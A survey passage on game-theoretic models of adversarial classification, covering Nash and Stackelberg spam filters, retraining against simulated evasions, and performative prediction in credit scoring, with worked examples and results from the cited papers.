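Under the bound, the defender must regularise more if the attacker can change mail easily. If ρ_a is 8, a ρ_d of 0.125 is enough, but if ρ_a is 0.5, the defender needs a ρ_d of 2. The formula for the attacker's reply suggests why. When ρ_a is small, a slight change in the filter causes a large change in the mail, and when ρ_d is small, the filter also reacts strongly to changes in the mail. If both sides react strongly, the game can have more than one equilibrium.

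A second equilibrium would be a practical danger because the players would have no way to know which one to use. In the game of chicken, each of the two pure equilibria has one driver going straight and the other yielding. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which the other yields, both go straight and crash. A provider might likewise compute one equilibrium while the spammers play their part in another, and the costs could be arbitrarily high for both. This problem doesn't arise in a zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy of one player works equally well with any equilibrium strategy of the other, but it arises here because the model lets the players' interests overlap.

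*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) had already claimed to identify conditions for a unique equilibrium, but the proof was faulty. It relied on a matrix of second derivatives that describes how each player's incentives change as either player moves. The proof split this matrix into a sum of two matrices, showed that every eigenvalue of each had a positive real part, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which doesn't follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, as does the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (5, 1), but their sum, with rows (2, 5) and (5, 2), has eigenvalues 7 and −3. The argument also needed the original matrix to be positive definite, which positive eigenvalues don't guarantee unless the matrix is symmetric.

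Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, found the error and became a co-author of the 2012 paper. The error left the 2009 claim unproved, but not necessarily false. The new proof splits the matrix into three parts. The first contains the curvature of the losses, and the equal-curvature condition makes it positive semidefinite. The second combines the slopes of the losses with the regularisation, and the bound makes it positive definite. The third contains the rest of the penalties and is also positive semidefinite. The whole matrix is therefore positive definite, and the equilibrium is unique by Rosen's 1965 theorem.

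### Reaching it

Alternating retraining may never reach an equilibrium, even when there is only one. Suppose each player's move is a single number, the defender's best reply to x is 2x, and the attacker's best reply to w is −2w. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. But if the attacker starts at 1, the replies are 2, −4, −8, 16 and so on, each further from 0 than the last.

Brückner and colleagues avoid this with two algorithms that control the size of each step. The first, a line search, finds both players' best replies to the current pair of strategies and usually moves only part of the way towards them. It picks a step that sufficiently reduces a weighted total of what the players could still gain by switching. This total is zero only at an equilibrium. The second, an extragradient method, takes a trial step, then uses both players' gradients at the new point to take the real step.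 Both algorithms converge to the unique equilibrium if the conditions hold. The defender runs both sides of the game on its own computer before releasing the filter, so a real spammer doesn't have to follow either algorithm.

To test the uniqueness bound, they drew 400 emails at random and ran the extragradient method from a random starting point until it converged. They then ran the line search on the same emails from a different random start and measured how far its weights were from the first solution. They repeated this ten times for each setting of the two parameters. The two methods always agreed to within numerical accuracy when the bound held, and still agreed when ρ_d was as little as a quarter of what the bound requires. The bound is therefore sufficient but probably stricter than necessary, although ten runs could miss a second equilibrium that is hard to find.

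With still less regularisation, some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria. The paper describes these as violations by a factor of 8 or 16, but the settings in its plot are 1/16 and 1/64 of the required value, and Brückner's thesis contains the same mismatch. These problems therefore begin somewhere above a factor of 4, but the experiment doesn't show exactly where.

### Against an equilibrium attacker

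Brückner and colleagues could not be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium, so they simulated spammers who do. The defender trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, and the attacker worked out its equilibrium alterations from a separate sample of the same size. The researchers repeated this 100 times on each of four collections of mail. The largest came from an email service provider and held 169,612 messages from 2007 to 2010. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of spam that the filter blocks with the share of blocked mail that is spam. A perfect filter scores 1.

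| Collection | Ordinary filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, attack | Nash filter, no attack | Nash filter, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter's F-measure is almost the same with or without the attack. Compared with the ordinary filter, logistic regression, it scores 0.033 lower when nobody attacks and 0.013 higher when somebody does. A provider choosing between the two by average F-measure would prefer the Nash filter only if it thought an attack was more than about 72% likely. On the mailing lists, the threshold is 14%.

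Like the test of the attacker-aware filter of 2004, this one uses the attack the new filter was designed for. It may also overstate how well ordinary logistic regression performs, because the simulated attacker targets the Nash filter in both cases. A spammer who knew that the provider used the ordinary filter could target it directly and probably do more damage.

### Real mail from later years

A second test used real spam in the order it had arrived. Brückner and colleagues trained filters on samples of 400 from the 2,000 oldest emails in each collection, tuned them on the next 2,000, and tested them on the rest, divided into 20 successive periods. With four collections, this gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 of them and significantly worse in 5. They also tested a Nash version of the support vector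 machine, another standard linear classifier. It replaces the logistic loss with a smoothed version of the support vector machine's loss. It beat the ordinary support vector machine in 65 comparisons and lost in 2.

The Nash filters also outperformed a zero-sum filter, which is trained for the worst case in which the attacker removes up to 25 words from each spam message. Nash logistic regression beat this filter 57 times and lost to it 5 times, which supports modeling the attacker with its own objective instead of assuming a zero-sum game.

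This is better evidence than the simulated attack, because real spammers wrote the mail without regard to the model. The advantage was especially clear on the provider's collection and slight on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months. Brückner and colleagues think the mail hardly changed in that time. But the spammers were responding to the filters in use then and had never seen a Nash filter. The test therefore shows that Nash filters lose less accuracy as mail changes, but not how spammers would respond to them.

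It also leaves out the obvious alternative of retraining an ordinary filter as new mail comes in. None of the filters were retrained after their first 400 emails. In a separate test on the provider's mail with up to 3,200 training emails, the Nash filters' advantage shrank as the training set grew. They also took longer to train than ordinary filters, up to 150 times as long with the line search. A large provider with plenty of recent mail would probably gain less than these results suggest.

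### The attacker's unknown cost

The defender has to know ρ_a, the weight of the attacker's penalty for changing mail, to compute the equilibrium and check that it is unique. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_a from the 2,000 emails set aside for tuning. These emails were newer than the training mail, so the researchers hoped spammers' habits had changed enough to show how readily spammers alter their messages. But changing ρ_a made almost no difference to the F-measure on those emails, so they couldn't estimate it this way. They fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, values that generally worked best across many settings of ρ_d.

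The defender's parameter, ρ_d, was easier to choose. For a fixed ρ_a, tuning on the newer emails gave a value close to the best one for the test mail. When ρ_a is 8, a ρ_d of at least 0.125 guarantees a unique equilibrium, but the paper doesn't list the values used in the later tests, so those filters may have come from games with more than one equilibrium. Even a unique equilibrium would depend on the costs assumed for the spammer, and a real spammer's costs could be quite different.

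The model also lets the attacker add a fraction of a word, whereas a real email either contains a word or doesn't. Brückner and colleagues expect this freedom to make the filter more defensive than it needs to be, though less so than a worst-case filter. If the attacker could make only all-or-nothing changes, the existence proof would no longer apply, and the game might have no pure equilibrium, as later happens with image classifiers.

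### One game after another

The equilibrium applies to a single round of the game. If the defender adds each attack to the training data and updates the filter, Brückner and colleagues say the situation is better modelled as the same static game played repeatedly, with both sides moving simultaneously each time. In his thesis, Brückner doesn't treat this as a repeated game in the strict sense, because spammers typically rent networks of hijacked computers and want each campaign to make a profit, and an email provider can't let its filter perform badly for a while just to learn more about them. He also notes that testing a truly repeated game would require playing several rounds against a real attacker.

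This assumption removes long-term planning, but the rounds still affect each other. If last month's altered spam becomes this month's training data, the attacker's penalty is measured from that altered spam, so it covers only new changes and not those already made to evade the filter's old weights. Each month may then have a unique equilibrium that differs from the previous month's. The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover whether this sequence settles, so a provider that computes the equilibrium correctly every month could still end up changing the filter every month.

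### A Gaussian game with smaller and smaller steps

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) searches for an equilibrium using best responses, but makes each adjustment smaller than the last. The data fall into two classes, positive (such as spam) and negative, and each class follows a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to several dimensions. The attacker can alter only positive inputs, by applying a linear transformation and adding Gaussian noise, and the average squared change must stay below a limit ε. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, tries to catch as many positives as possible while labelling at least a share 1 − δ of the negatives correctly.

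The share of positives that the classifier catches and the share it misses always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, which is strategically the same as zero-sum. In round k, each player moves a fraction ϖ/k of the way towards its best response, where ϖ is between 0 and 1. This resembles fictitious play, but the average of two linear classifiers is another linear classifier, so the defender never has to choose among old filters at random. Farokhi claims that play converges, based on the constant-sum property and a general theorem from 2010.

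In a two-dimensional example with ε = 2 and 99% of negatives labelled correctly, the classifier misses 0.07% of positives without an attack, 34.49% when it is attacked unprepared, and 15.26% at the computed equilibrium. Farokhi also uses health records from 70,000 people, imagining someone with heart disease who forges a record to pass a life-insurance test. Here the classifier misses 20% of positives without an attack, 97.58% when it is attacked unprepared, and 63.03% at the computed equilibrium, so most forged records still pass even when the classifier is prepared.

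These results may be only approximate equilibria. The formula for the attacker's average squared change leaves out the interaction between the linear transformation and the average shift that the noise adds. When both push an input in the same direction, the real change can exceed the stated limit. Farokhi also converts each player's task into a convex one, which is valid only if that player succeeds at least half the time. Since one player succeeds exactly when the other fails, both can meet that requirement only if the classifier misses exactly 50% of positives.

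## Filters designed to be attacked after release

A Nash filter is suited to defending against spammers who have to guess what it will block, but many spammers can test a live filter first. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) lists three conditions for using a Nash filter safely. The attacker must play its part in the equilibrium, that equilibrium must be the only one, and the attacker must know nothing about the filter before altering the mail. If any of these conditions fails, the Nash filter has no guarantee.

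Their alternative is a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader, which assumes from the start that the spammer will study the filter. Choosing the filter becomes a two-level optimisation problem:

- choose the filter w that minimises the defender's cost(w, a(w))
- where a(w) is the alteration a that minimises the attacker's cost(w, a)

Before scoring any candidate filter, the defender must work out the spammer's best response to it. At a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the defender's filter only has to be the best one for the current mail.

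### A less accurate filter that does better

A small example shows how the two answers can differ. Suppose a provider can release either a word filter, which uses only the words in a message, or a mixed filter, which also uses the sender's record. The spammer can send plain or disguised spam. The spammer's payoff is the share of spam delivered, minus 0.35 if the spam is disguised.

| Filter | Spam | Catch rate | Spammer's payoff |
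|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Plain | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Word | Disguised | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | Plain | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | Disguised | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The word filter catches more spam than the mixed filter whether the spam is plain or disguised, so the word filter is the defender's best response to both. The spammer's best response to the word filter is to disguise the spam. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the word filter against disguised spam, with a catch rate of 0.5.

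A provider that leads compares what would happen after releasing each filter. Against the mixed filter, a disguise gets another 0.3 of the spam delivered but costs the spammer 0.35, so the spammer doesn't use one. The provider therefore releases the mixed filter and catches 0.7 of the spam. The spammer is better off too, with 0.30 instead of 0.15, because it no longer pays for disguises. In a zero-sum game, both sides couldn't gain, and leading would never get the defender more than the value of the game.

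Ordinary retraining would undo this result. Once plain spam arrives, the word filter performs better on the data, since it would catch 0.9 of that spam. A provider that retrains on those data will switch to the word filter, the spammer will start disguising, and play will settle at 0.5, an outcome that is worse for both sides. To keep the 0.7, the provider has to keep using a filter that performs second best on its own data.

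### Predicting the spammer's reply

Two-level problems are hard to solve in general, and NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify the problem by letting the features of an altered email take any numerical values. Each altered email then has the form x_i + τ_i · w, so one number, τ_i, describes the attack on each email. If the attacker's loss is logistic and all emails count equally, the attack on a given filter is the same as in Nash logistic regression. But the defender, who moves first, also accounts for how the attack will change when w changes.

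Large weights look less attractive once the defender allows for this. Suppose a spam message has a score of 2, the squared length of w is 4 and ρ_a is 8. The attack lowers the score by about 0.4. Doubling every weight doubles the original score to 4, but the attack now lowers it by about 1.8.

In a simpler version, the attacker's loss rises at a constant rate with an email's score, and the attacker lowers every email's score by κ = |w|²/ρ_a. A defender using a support vector machine can prepare for this attack simply by training with uneven margins. Training then aims to score spam at least 1 + κ and legitimate email at most −(1 − κ), so that spam can lose κ and still be blocked.

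In principle, the leader's training loss should never be higher than at the Nash equilibrium, because the leader could always release the Nash filter, and the spammer's best response to it would be the same as before. But the two-level problem can have several local optima, and standard solvers may stop at one that isn't the best.

Brückner and Scheffer tested three Stackelberg filters on the same four collections of mail that they later used for the Nash filters. The design was much the same, with 80 comparisons between any two methods on later mail. The filter that expects a logistic attacker did best of the three:

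| Compared with | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg filter, worst-case attacker | 48 | 9 |
| Support vector machine hardened against feature scaling | 30 | 18 |
| Stackelberg filter, linear attacker | 23 | 10 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 |

The last row is close to a tie, with no significant difference in the other 50 comparisons. Against ordinary logistic regression, the Nash filter had the better record, with 72 wins and no losses. But this test could hardly show the benefit of leading, because the spammers in these collections had never studied any of the filters.

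The predicted attacks also shrink as the penalty for changing mail, ρ_a, rises. When ρ_a is 4, the attacker adds an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and removes 17.6. At 16, the averages fall to 9.9 and 11.6, and at 1,024 the attacker adds and removes less than one word per message.

### When disguise stops paying

Two other groups had already looked for such a stopping point. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton asked in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* (2007) whether the "seemingly never ending game" between classifier and attacker could end, and developed their model further in a longer paper, *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010). Liu and Chawla noted in *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning* (2009) that retraining could go on indefinitely, and sought an equilibrium instead.

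In both groups' models the attacker leads and the classifier follows. Brückner and Scheffer object that this has the attacker disclose how the mail will change before the defender commits to a filter, which leaves the defender with an ordinary training problem. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues have a partial answer. In their account, the defender has already chosen the features and the type of classifier before the game starts, and afterwards only adjusts the settings. The attacker picks a disguise in the knowledge that this adjustment will follow. (Which player really leads when both keep updating is a problem that returns with credit scoring.)

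One example is a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails in a day. An attacker who controls the computer could avoid detection by sending almost none, but would then earn almost nothing. The defender can't set the limit very low without flagging legitimate computers. The attacker ends up sending the most profitable number that avoids detection, and neither side has a reason to change.

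Refitting a filter can by itself limit how much spam is worth disguising. In one calculation, a cue such as a blacklisted address appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Spam makes up 80% of all mail, and blocking a legitimate message costs three times as much as delivering a spam message. The spammer hides the cue in some of the spam, and the filter adjusts. As the spammer hides the cue more often, more spam gets through, until only 32.5% of spam still contains it. Beyond that point, even a message without the cue is so likely to be spam that the best filter blocks everything, so the spammer stops just short of it, with 67.5% of the spam delivered.

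If blocking a legitimate message does six times as much harm, the game settles at a stable equilibrium that is even worse for the defender. The spammer hides the cue until it remains in 15% of spam, and the best filter then delivers all mail, including spam.

Penalties for disguise help the defender more reliably. Kantarcioglu and colleagues simulated mail with six numerical features. An undisguised spam message that gets through earns 1, and the profit falls in proportion to the size of the change. They searched for the attacker's best disguise at three penalty rates:

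| Cost of blocking legitimate mail, relative to missing spam | Attacker's gain, no disguise | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

When disguise carries no penalty, it more than doubles the attacker's gain in the first two rows, but at a penalty of 0.2 it adds almost nothing. The search was random and may have missed better disguises. In the bottom row, where a false alarm counts ten times as much as missed spam, 61% of undisguised spam gets through, so an attacker may stop disguising spam simply because the filter is lenient.

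Small penalties may not change what the attacker does. In simulations with a single feature, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found that a low penalty cut the attacker's profit but barely changed the disguise. The disguise shrank noticeably only after the penalty passed a threshold, and raising the penalty much further made little difference. For features that are simply present or absent, only a very heavy penalty discouraged disguise.

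The earlier paper states a theorem, without its proof, that once the attacker has used the equilibrium disguise, neither side will change its strategy in any finite number of further rounds. This relies on the attacker expecting the filter to adjust after every change. An attacker who looked only at the current filter, as the simulated spammer of 2004 did, might see an immediate gain and restart the exchange. The theorem also assumes that play has already reached the equilibrium, and doesn't show that retraining will lead there.

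### Choosing features that last

The defender can use these equilibria to decide which features are worth collecting. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compare three features whose distributions imply error rates of about 16%, 11% and 7% if nobody disguises anything. The attacker faces the largest penalty for disguising the first feature and no penalty for disguising the third. At equilibrium the error rates are 16%, 13% and 23%. The second feature is therefore the best choice, although the third is more accurate without disguise and the first carries a larger penalty.

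Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also applied the method to 5,850 records from an online lender, where applicants can lie about some details more easily than others. A naive Bayes classifier separated good loans from bad with 89.95% accuracy on the original data. If lying cost nothing, accuracy fell to about 61%. If it cost $500 to improve any of five items on the credit record by one level, accuracy was 72.28%, and it was similar at $300, $400 and $600. They conclude that the lender needn't prepare for the worst case, a precaution that might mean charging good borrowers more.

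The 89.95% figure probably overstates the classifier's performance. Many of the "bad" records were applications that the lender had removed for various reasons. The researchers made them look worse by cutting the applicant's income to a third, tripling the debt ratio and lowering the credit score, so the classifier was partly detecting those edits. They also assumed the penalties instead of measuring them.

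### Retraining on every past attack

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, give the lead back to the defender. They want the classifier with the lowest loss after the attacker has responded, but an earlier method for this two-level problem could handle only 10 to 30 features. Their algorithm, RAD, approximates the answer by retraining:

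1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example in the original data, find the attacker's best evasion of the current classifier. If no evasion pays, use the example unchanged.
3. Add every evasion not already stored for that example, and keep all the earlier ones.
4. If step 3 added anything, retrain on the original data and all stored evasions, then go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

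A defender can run all of this before release by simulating the attacks. In the experiments, runs that met the stopping condition took 5 to 20 rounds.

RAD prevents the two-round oscillation of 2004 because it keeps the spam from both rounds in its training data. Neither group of good words would then look like reliable evidence of legitimate mail, so a spammer would need to find a third group. If the number of possible evasions is finite, the process must eventually end, because every round except the last adds at least one new evasion.

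Stopping also provides a guarantee. When RAD stops, the attacker's best evasions of the final classifier are already in that classifier's training data. The training loss therefore includes the loss on those evasions, plus losses on the original spam and on older attacks, which can't be negative. It follows that:

lowest achievable loss under attack ≤ final classifier's loss under attack ≤ its training loss

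Li and colleagues state the result for the lowest achievable loss, and describe RAD as minimising an upper bound on that loss. Their proof also covers the classifier that the defender will use. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender deletes old attacks or gives them less weight to restore the original balance of the data, because one of those attacks may be the most effective now.

However, the upper bound can be too loose to be useful, as in the cue game. RAD first trains the filter to watch A, then adds spam with A hidden to the data. It retrains the filter to watch B, then adds spam with B hidden. The data now hold three versions of each spam message. Watching A catches 0.9 of the originals, none of those with A hidden and 0.9 of those with B hidden. Watching B catches 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so RAD goes back to A. The spammer's best reply is again to hide A. That spam is already in the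 data, so RAD stops, leaving a filter that catches none of it.

If the filter can also check cue C, which the spammer can't hide, RAD settles on C and catches 0.7 of the spam. So keeping old attacks can help RAD find a good pure strategy when one exists, but it won't produce the 0.4 mix.

### What the guarantee needs

The proof applies only if RAD stops because no new evasions are left. If features can take any numerical value, each new evasion may differ slightly from all the stored ones. A defender can instead stop once the classifier barely changes, but the proof doesn't cover that rule.

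RAD also has to find the attacker's best evasion, which is NP-hard in many models. Li and colleagues change one feature at a time as long as this helps the attacker, then repeat the search from random starting points. If the search sometimes misses the best evasion, a weaker form of the guarantee still holds. For example, with 1,000 malicious examples and a 1% chance of failure on each, their formula adds about 19 missed examples to the bound, which then holds with 95% probability. In their tests, the failure rate fell quickly as they added starting points.

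On emails from the Enron collection with 30 features, RAD did nearly as well as a method that directly optimises the loss under attack, and ran much faster. It also worked with 2,000 word-frequency features and on images of handwritten digits. The retrained classifiers stayed accurate however easy it was to alter the inputs, while ordinary classifiers did much worse when it was easy. Retraining did not significantly reduce accuracy on unaltered digits, even though it greatly increased the number of malicious examples in the training data.

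These tests mostly used the attacks that RAD had trained against. Li and colleagues also tried an attacker whose costs followed a different formula than the defender had assumed, and the filter remained robust. The defender's error was fairly mild, since the attacker still made the same kinds of change. If a spammer moved the sales pitch into a picture, the guarantee wouldn't apply, because a search over words doesn't cover that change.

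A test with human attackers comes closer to a real mismatch. In an earlier experiment, people had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter, and researchers had modelled their attempts. Li and colleagues used this model in place of the optimising attacker. The retrained filter caught more of the emails people had written than an ordinary filter did. People were much less effective than the computed attacks, so training against an optimising attacker may prepare a filter for stronger attacks than it will usually face. But the test was small, with only ten emails, and the people who wrote them had been trying to beat a different filter.

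## A credit-scoring model retrained on applicants who adapt

Loan applicants also adapt to the model that scores them, but they aren't adversaries in the way that spammers are. If an applicant would repay a loan, the bank wants to lend to her. Even someone who closes a few credit cards just to improve her score gains nothing from the bank's losses. Still, the two sides can end up in a similar cycle, in which the bank trains a model on past borrowers, applicants learn which details count and change them, and the bank retrains on the changed applications.

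*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this cycle of retraining and adaptation settles. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Applicants' tactics are only one cause of this. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### From one model to the next

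Let θ be the model's list of weights, and let D(θ) be the applications that arrive when the bank uses that model. Retraining is then a map, G, from the current model to the next one:

- G(θ) = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ)
- θ is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ

A bank that retrains a stable model gets the same model back. If every applicant responds as well as possible to the current model, a stable model and the applicants' responses to it form a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because neither the bank nor any applicant could do better by changing only their own choice.

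Using this map means assuming that a model brings in the same applications no matter when the bank uses it. Applicants then can't become more skilled over the years, and nothing they did in response to earlier models carries over.

Some maps have no stable point. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Because the outcome jumps at ½, no prediction matches the outcome it causes, and with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

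### Overshooting

Retraining can also miss a stable point that does exist. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose score is above a threshold. A high threshold discourages weak applicants, so the next batch of data looks safe and the bank lowers the threshold. A low threshold attracts weak applicants, and the bank raises it again. If the next threshold is 10 minus k times the current one, and the bank starts at 0, the results depend on k:

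| k | Successive thresholds | Stable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.88, … | 6.67 |
| 1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, … | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25, 34.38, … | 4 |

The stable threshold is 10/(1 + k) in every row. Each retraining moves the bank's threshold to the other side of this value and multiplies the distance by k, so the threshold approaches the stable value only if k is below 1. Real scores have limits, and if the threshold had to stay between 0 and 10, the bank in the last row would alternate between 0 and 10. Its records would then be identical to those of the bank with k = 1.

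A bank with k just below 1 may not notice that it is converging. When k is 0.5, seven retrainings reduce the distance to less than 1% of its original value, but when k is 0.95 it takes 90. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes the same slowdown in the general theory.

Smaller steps can fix the overshooting. With k = 1.5, a bank that moves only halfway to each new threshold goes from 0 to 5, 3.75, 4.06 and 3.98, and soon settles at 4. But smaller steps don't help if a higher threshold leads the bank to raise it further. If each new threshold were 10 plus 1.5 times the current one, for example, the bank's threshold would keep rising without limit even with half steps.

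### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for convergence that uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other. It must never exceed ε times the distance between the two models.
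- Strong convexity, γ, is the smallest curvature of the loss as the weights change.
- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as either the weights or the data change.

For any two models θ and θ′, they prove that

distance from G(θ) to G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance from θ to θ′

The factor εβ/γ has the same role as k. If it is below 1, meaning ε < γ/β, retraining any two models brings them closer together. Exactly one model is then stable, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. A sharply curved loss helps because its minimum moves only a little when the data shift.

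The condition cannot be relaxed in general, because for any γ and β there are examples with ε at or above γ/β in which retraining never settles. The loss must also be curved. In one example without curvature, the weight lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is ε times the weight, and the loss is linear in the weight. The stable weight is 0, but retraining from anywhere else jumps between 1 and −1, however small ε is. A linear loss is lowest at one end of the range, so a slight change in the data can move the best weight to the opposite end. The cue game has the same problem, since the best filter switches completely from one cue to the other. A penalty on large weights adds the missing curvature.

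These results assume unlimited data. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below half of γ/β, and they guarantee only that the models end up near the stable one. The number of applications needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of features.

### The simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record has ten features. Simulated applicants could change three of them (how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they held). An applicant wants a low predicted risk of default but incurs a penalty of 1/(2ε) times the squared size of the change. The best response is to change each of the three features by −ε times its weight in the model. A larger ε reduces the penalty, so applicants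 change their features more. ε is also the sensitivity in the theorem.

The bank used logistic regression with a penalty that set γ to 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. β was at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only for values of ε below about 0.027. Of the four values tested (0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000), only 0.01 is below that limit.

Retraining converged within a few rounds at small values of ε and failed to converge when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, both open to manipulation, retraining settled close to the best possible model at ε = 25 but oscillated at ε = 100, so the change occurred somewhere between those values. If the penalty was the same in this version, 25 is roughly 900 times the largest ε at which the theorem guarantees convergence. Retraining could still settle above that limit because the limit is set for the worst possible reaction of the data,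 and these applicants' reactions were far from the worst.

The simulated applicants' changes were also unusually easy to correct for. Everyone faces the same weights and the same cost function, so everyone moves by the same amount, including the people who will default. A model with a free threshold could cancel this shift by moving only the threshold, and would settle after one retraining at any ε. The paper's loss penalises every weight and includes no free threshold, so the bank has to change its weights instead. The value of ε at which this simulation stops converging is therefore weak evidence about real lenders.

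The simulation makes two other simplifications. In the code, part of the whynot simulation package, applicants return to their original details before each response, although the package can also let them start from their altered ones. Changing a feature also never changes whether someone defaults. In reality, an applicant who uses less of her credit may become a safer borrower, and the bank would want to encourage that.

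### Widening the range

Several later papers look for ways to make retraining converge when the data react strongly. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems. In the threshold example, retraining on the latest data alone diverges when k is 1.5. If the bank instead responds to the average of its last two thresholds, the threshold goes through 0, 10, 2.5, 0.6, 7.7, 3.8 and 1.4, and the swings slowly die out around 4.

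*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining converges under strong feedback if the data contain even a small signal that doesn't depend on the model and the bank suitably normalises or regularises its retraining. Each round's predictions are a fixed part plus a multiple of the previous predictions (an affine recursion), which is the same form as 10 − (k × current threshold).

Competition could make convergence harder. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies several model owners who retrain at the same time on data that all their models have shaped. Suppose each of two banks sets its next threshold at 10 minus 0.6 times the sum of both current thresholds. Either bank's threshold would converge if the other's stayed fixed, since k would be 0.6. If both start at 0 and the banks retrain together, each threshold moves as if k were 1.2 and diverges.

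### Stable but not optimal

A stable model is the best one for the applications people submit in response to it, but a different model might lead them to submit applications that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after people have responded to it. When the data come from strategic applicants, this is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the bank as leader, which is also the goal when designing filters to withstand attack after release.

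"Performative Prediction" illustrates the gap between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, so a more extreme prediction also makes the true probability somewhat more extreme. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33, with average squared errors of 0.1875 and 0.1833. The optimal model has the lower error even though it exaggerates, because exaggerating makes the outcome more predictable. In lending, the equivalent might be a bank that overstates a customer's risk and charges so much interest that the customer defaults as predicted, which improves the bank's accuracy but is not good lending.

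Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models can differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. If the data change little in response to the model, a bank loses little by using the stable model instead of the optimal one.

### The slower player leads

All of this assumes that applicants finish adapting before the bank retrains. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption and argue that the player who adapts more slowly is in effect the leader. In one of their examples, an email provider retrains its filter every couple of hours while spammers change their messages once a week. A spammer's earnings that week therefore depend on the filter after it has been retrained on the new messages. A sensible spammer chooses messages with that retraining in mind, which makes the spammer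 the leader. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammer can respond to it, and the provider leads.

Ride-sharing drivers have used the same advantage against a pricing algorithm that reacts quickly to supply. Groups of them switched off their apps together, waited for fares to surge and then came back.

Updating slowly allows a player to lead but doesn't guarantee that it will. A bank that waits for applicants to adapt and then refits its model to the new data is still retraining, and will at best reach the stable point. In the paper, the slow bank instead tries slightly altered models, waits for applicants to respond to each, and moves towards those that did better. Under suitable conditions, including a large enough difference in speed, this leads to the bank's Stackelberg equilibrium. If the bank is much faster than the applicants and they learn from the results of their own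 choices, play approaches the equilibrium in which the applicants lead.

Leading isn't always an advantage. In one model, a bank uses linear regression and applicants can shift their features by a distance of up to B. Suppose B = 2 and the true weights have length 1. A bank that leads knows applicants will shift by the full 2, so it cuts its weights to a fifth of their true size. Its loss, apart from unavoidable noise, is 0.4, and applicants raise their scores by 0.4. Applicants who lead know a larger shift will make the bank trust the features less, so they shift by only 1. The bank then halves its weights, its loss falls to 0.25, and applicants raise their scores by 0.5. Both sides do better when the applicants lead. If B is 1 or less, it makes no difference who leads.

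However, this treats the applicants as a single player. One applicant among thousands cannot affect the bank's weights, so each would gain by shifting the full 2 while everyone else held back. The drivers succeeded because they acted together. Applicants who can't coordinate may never get the benefit of leading, because one applicant's restraint, like one spammer's, mostly helps the others.

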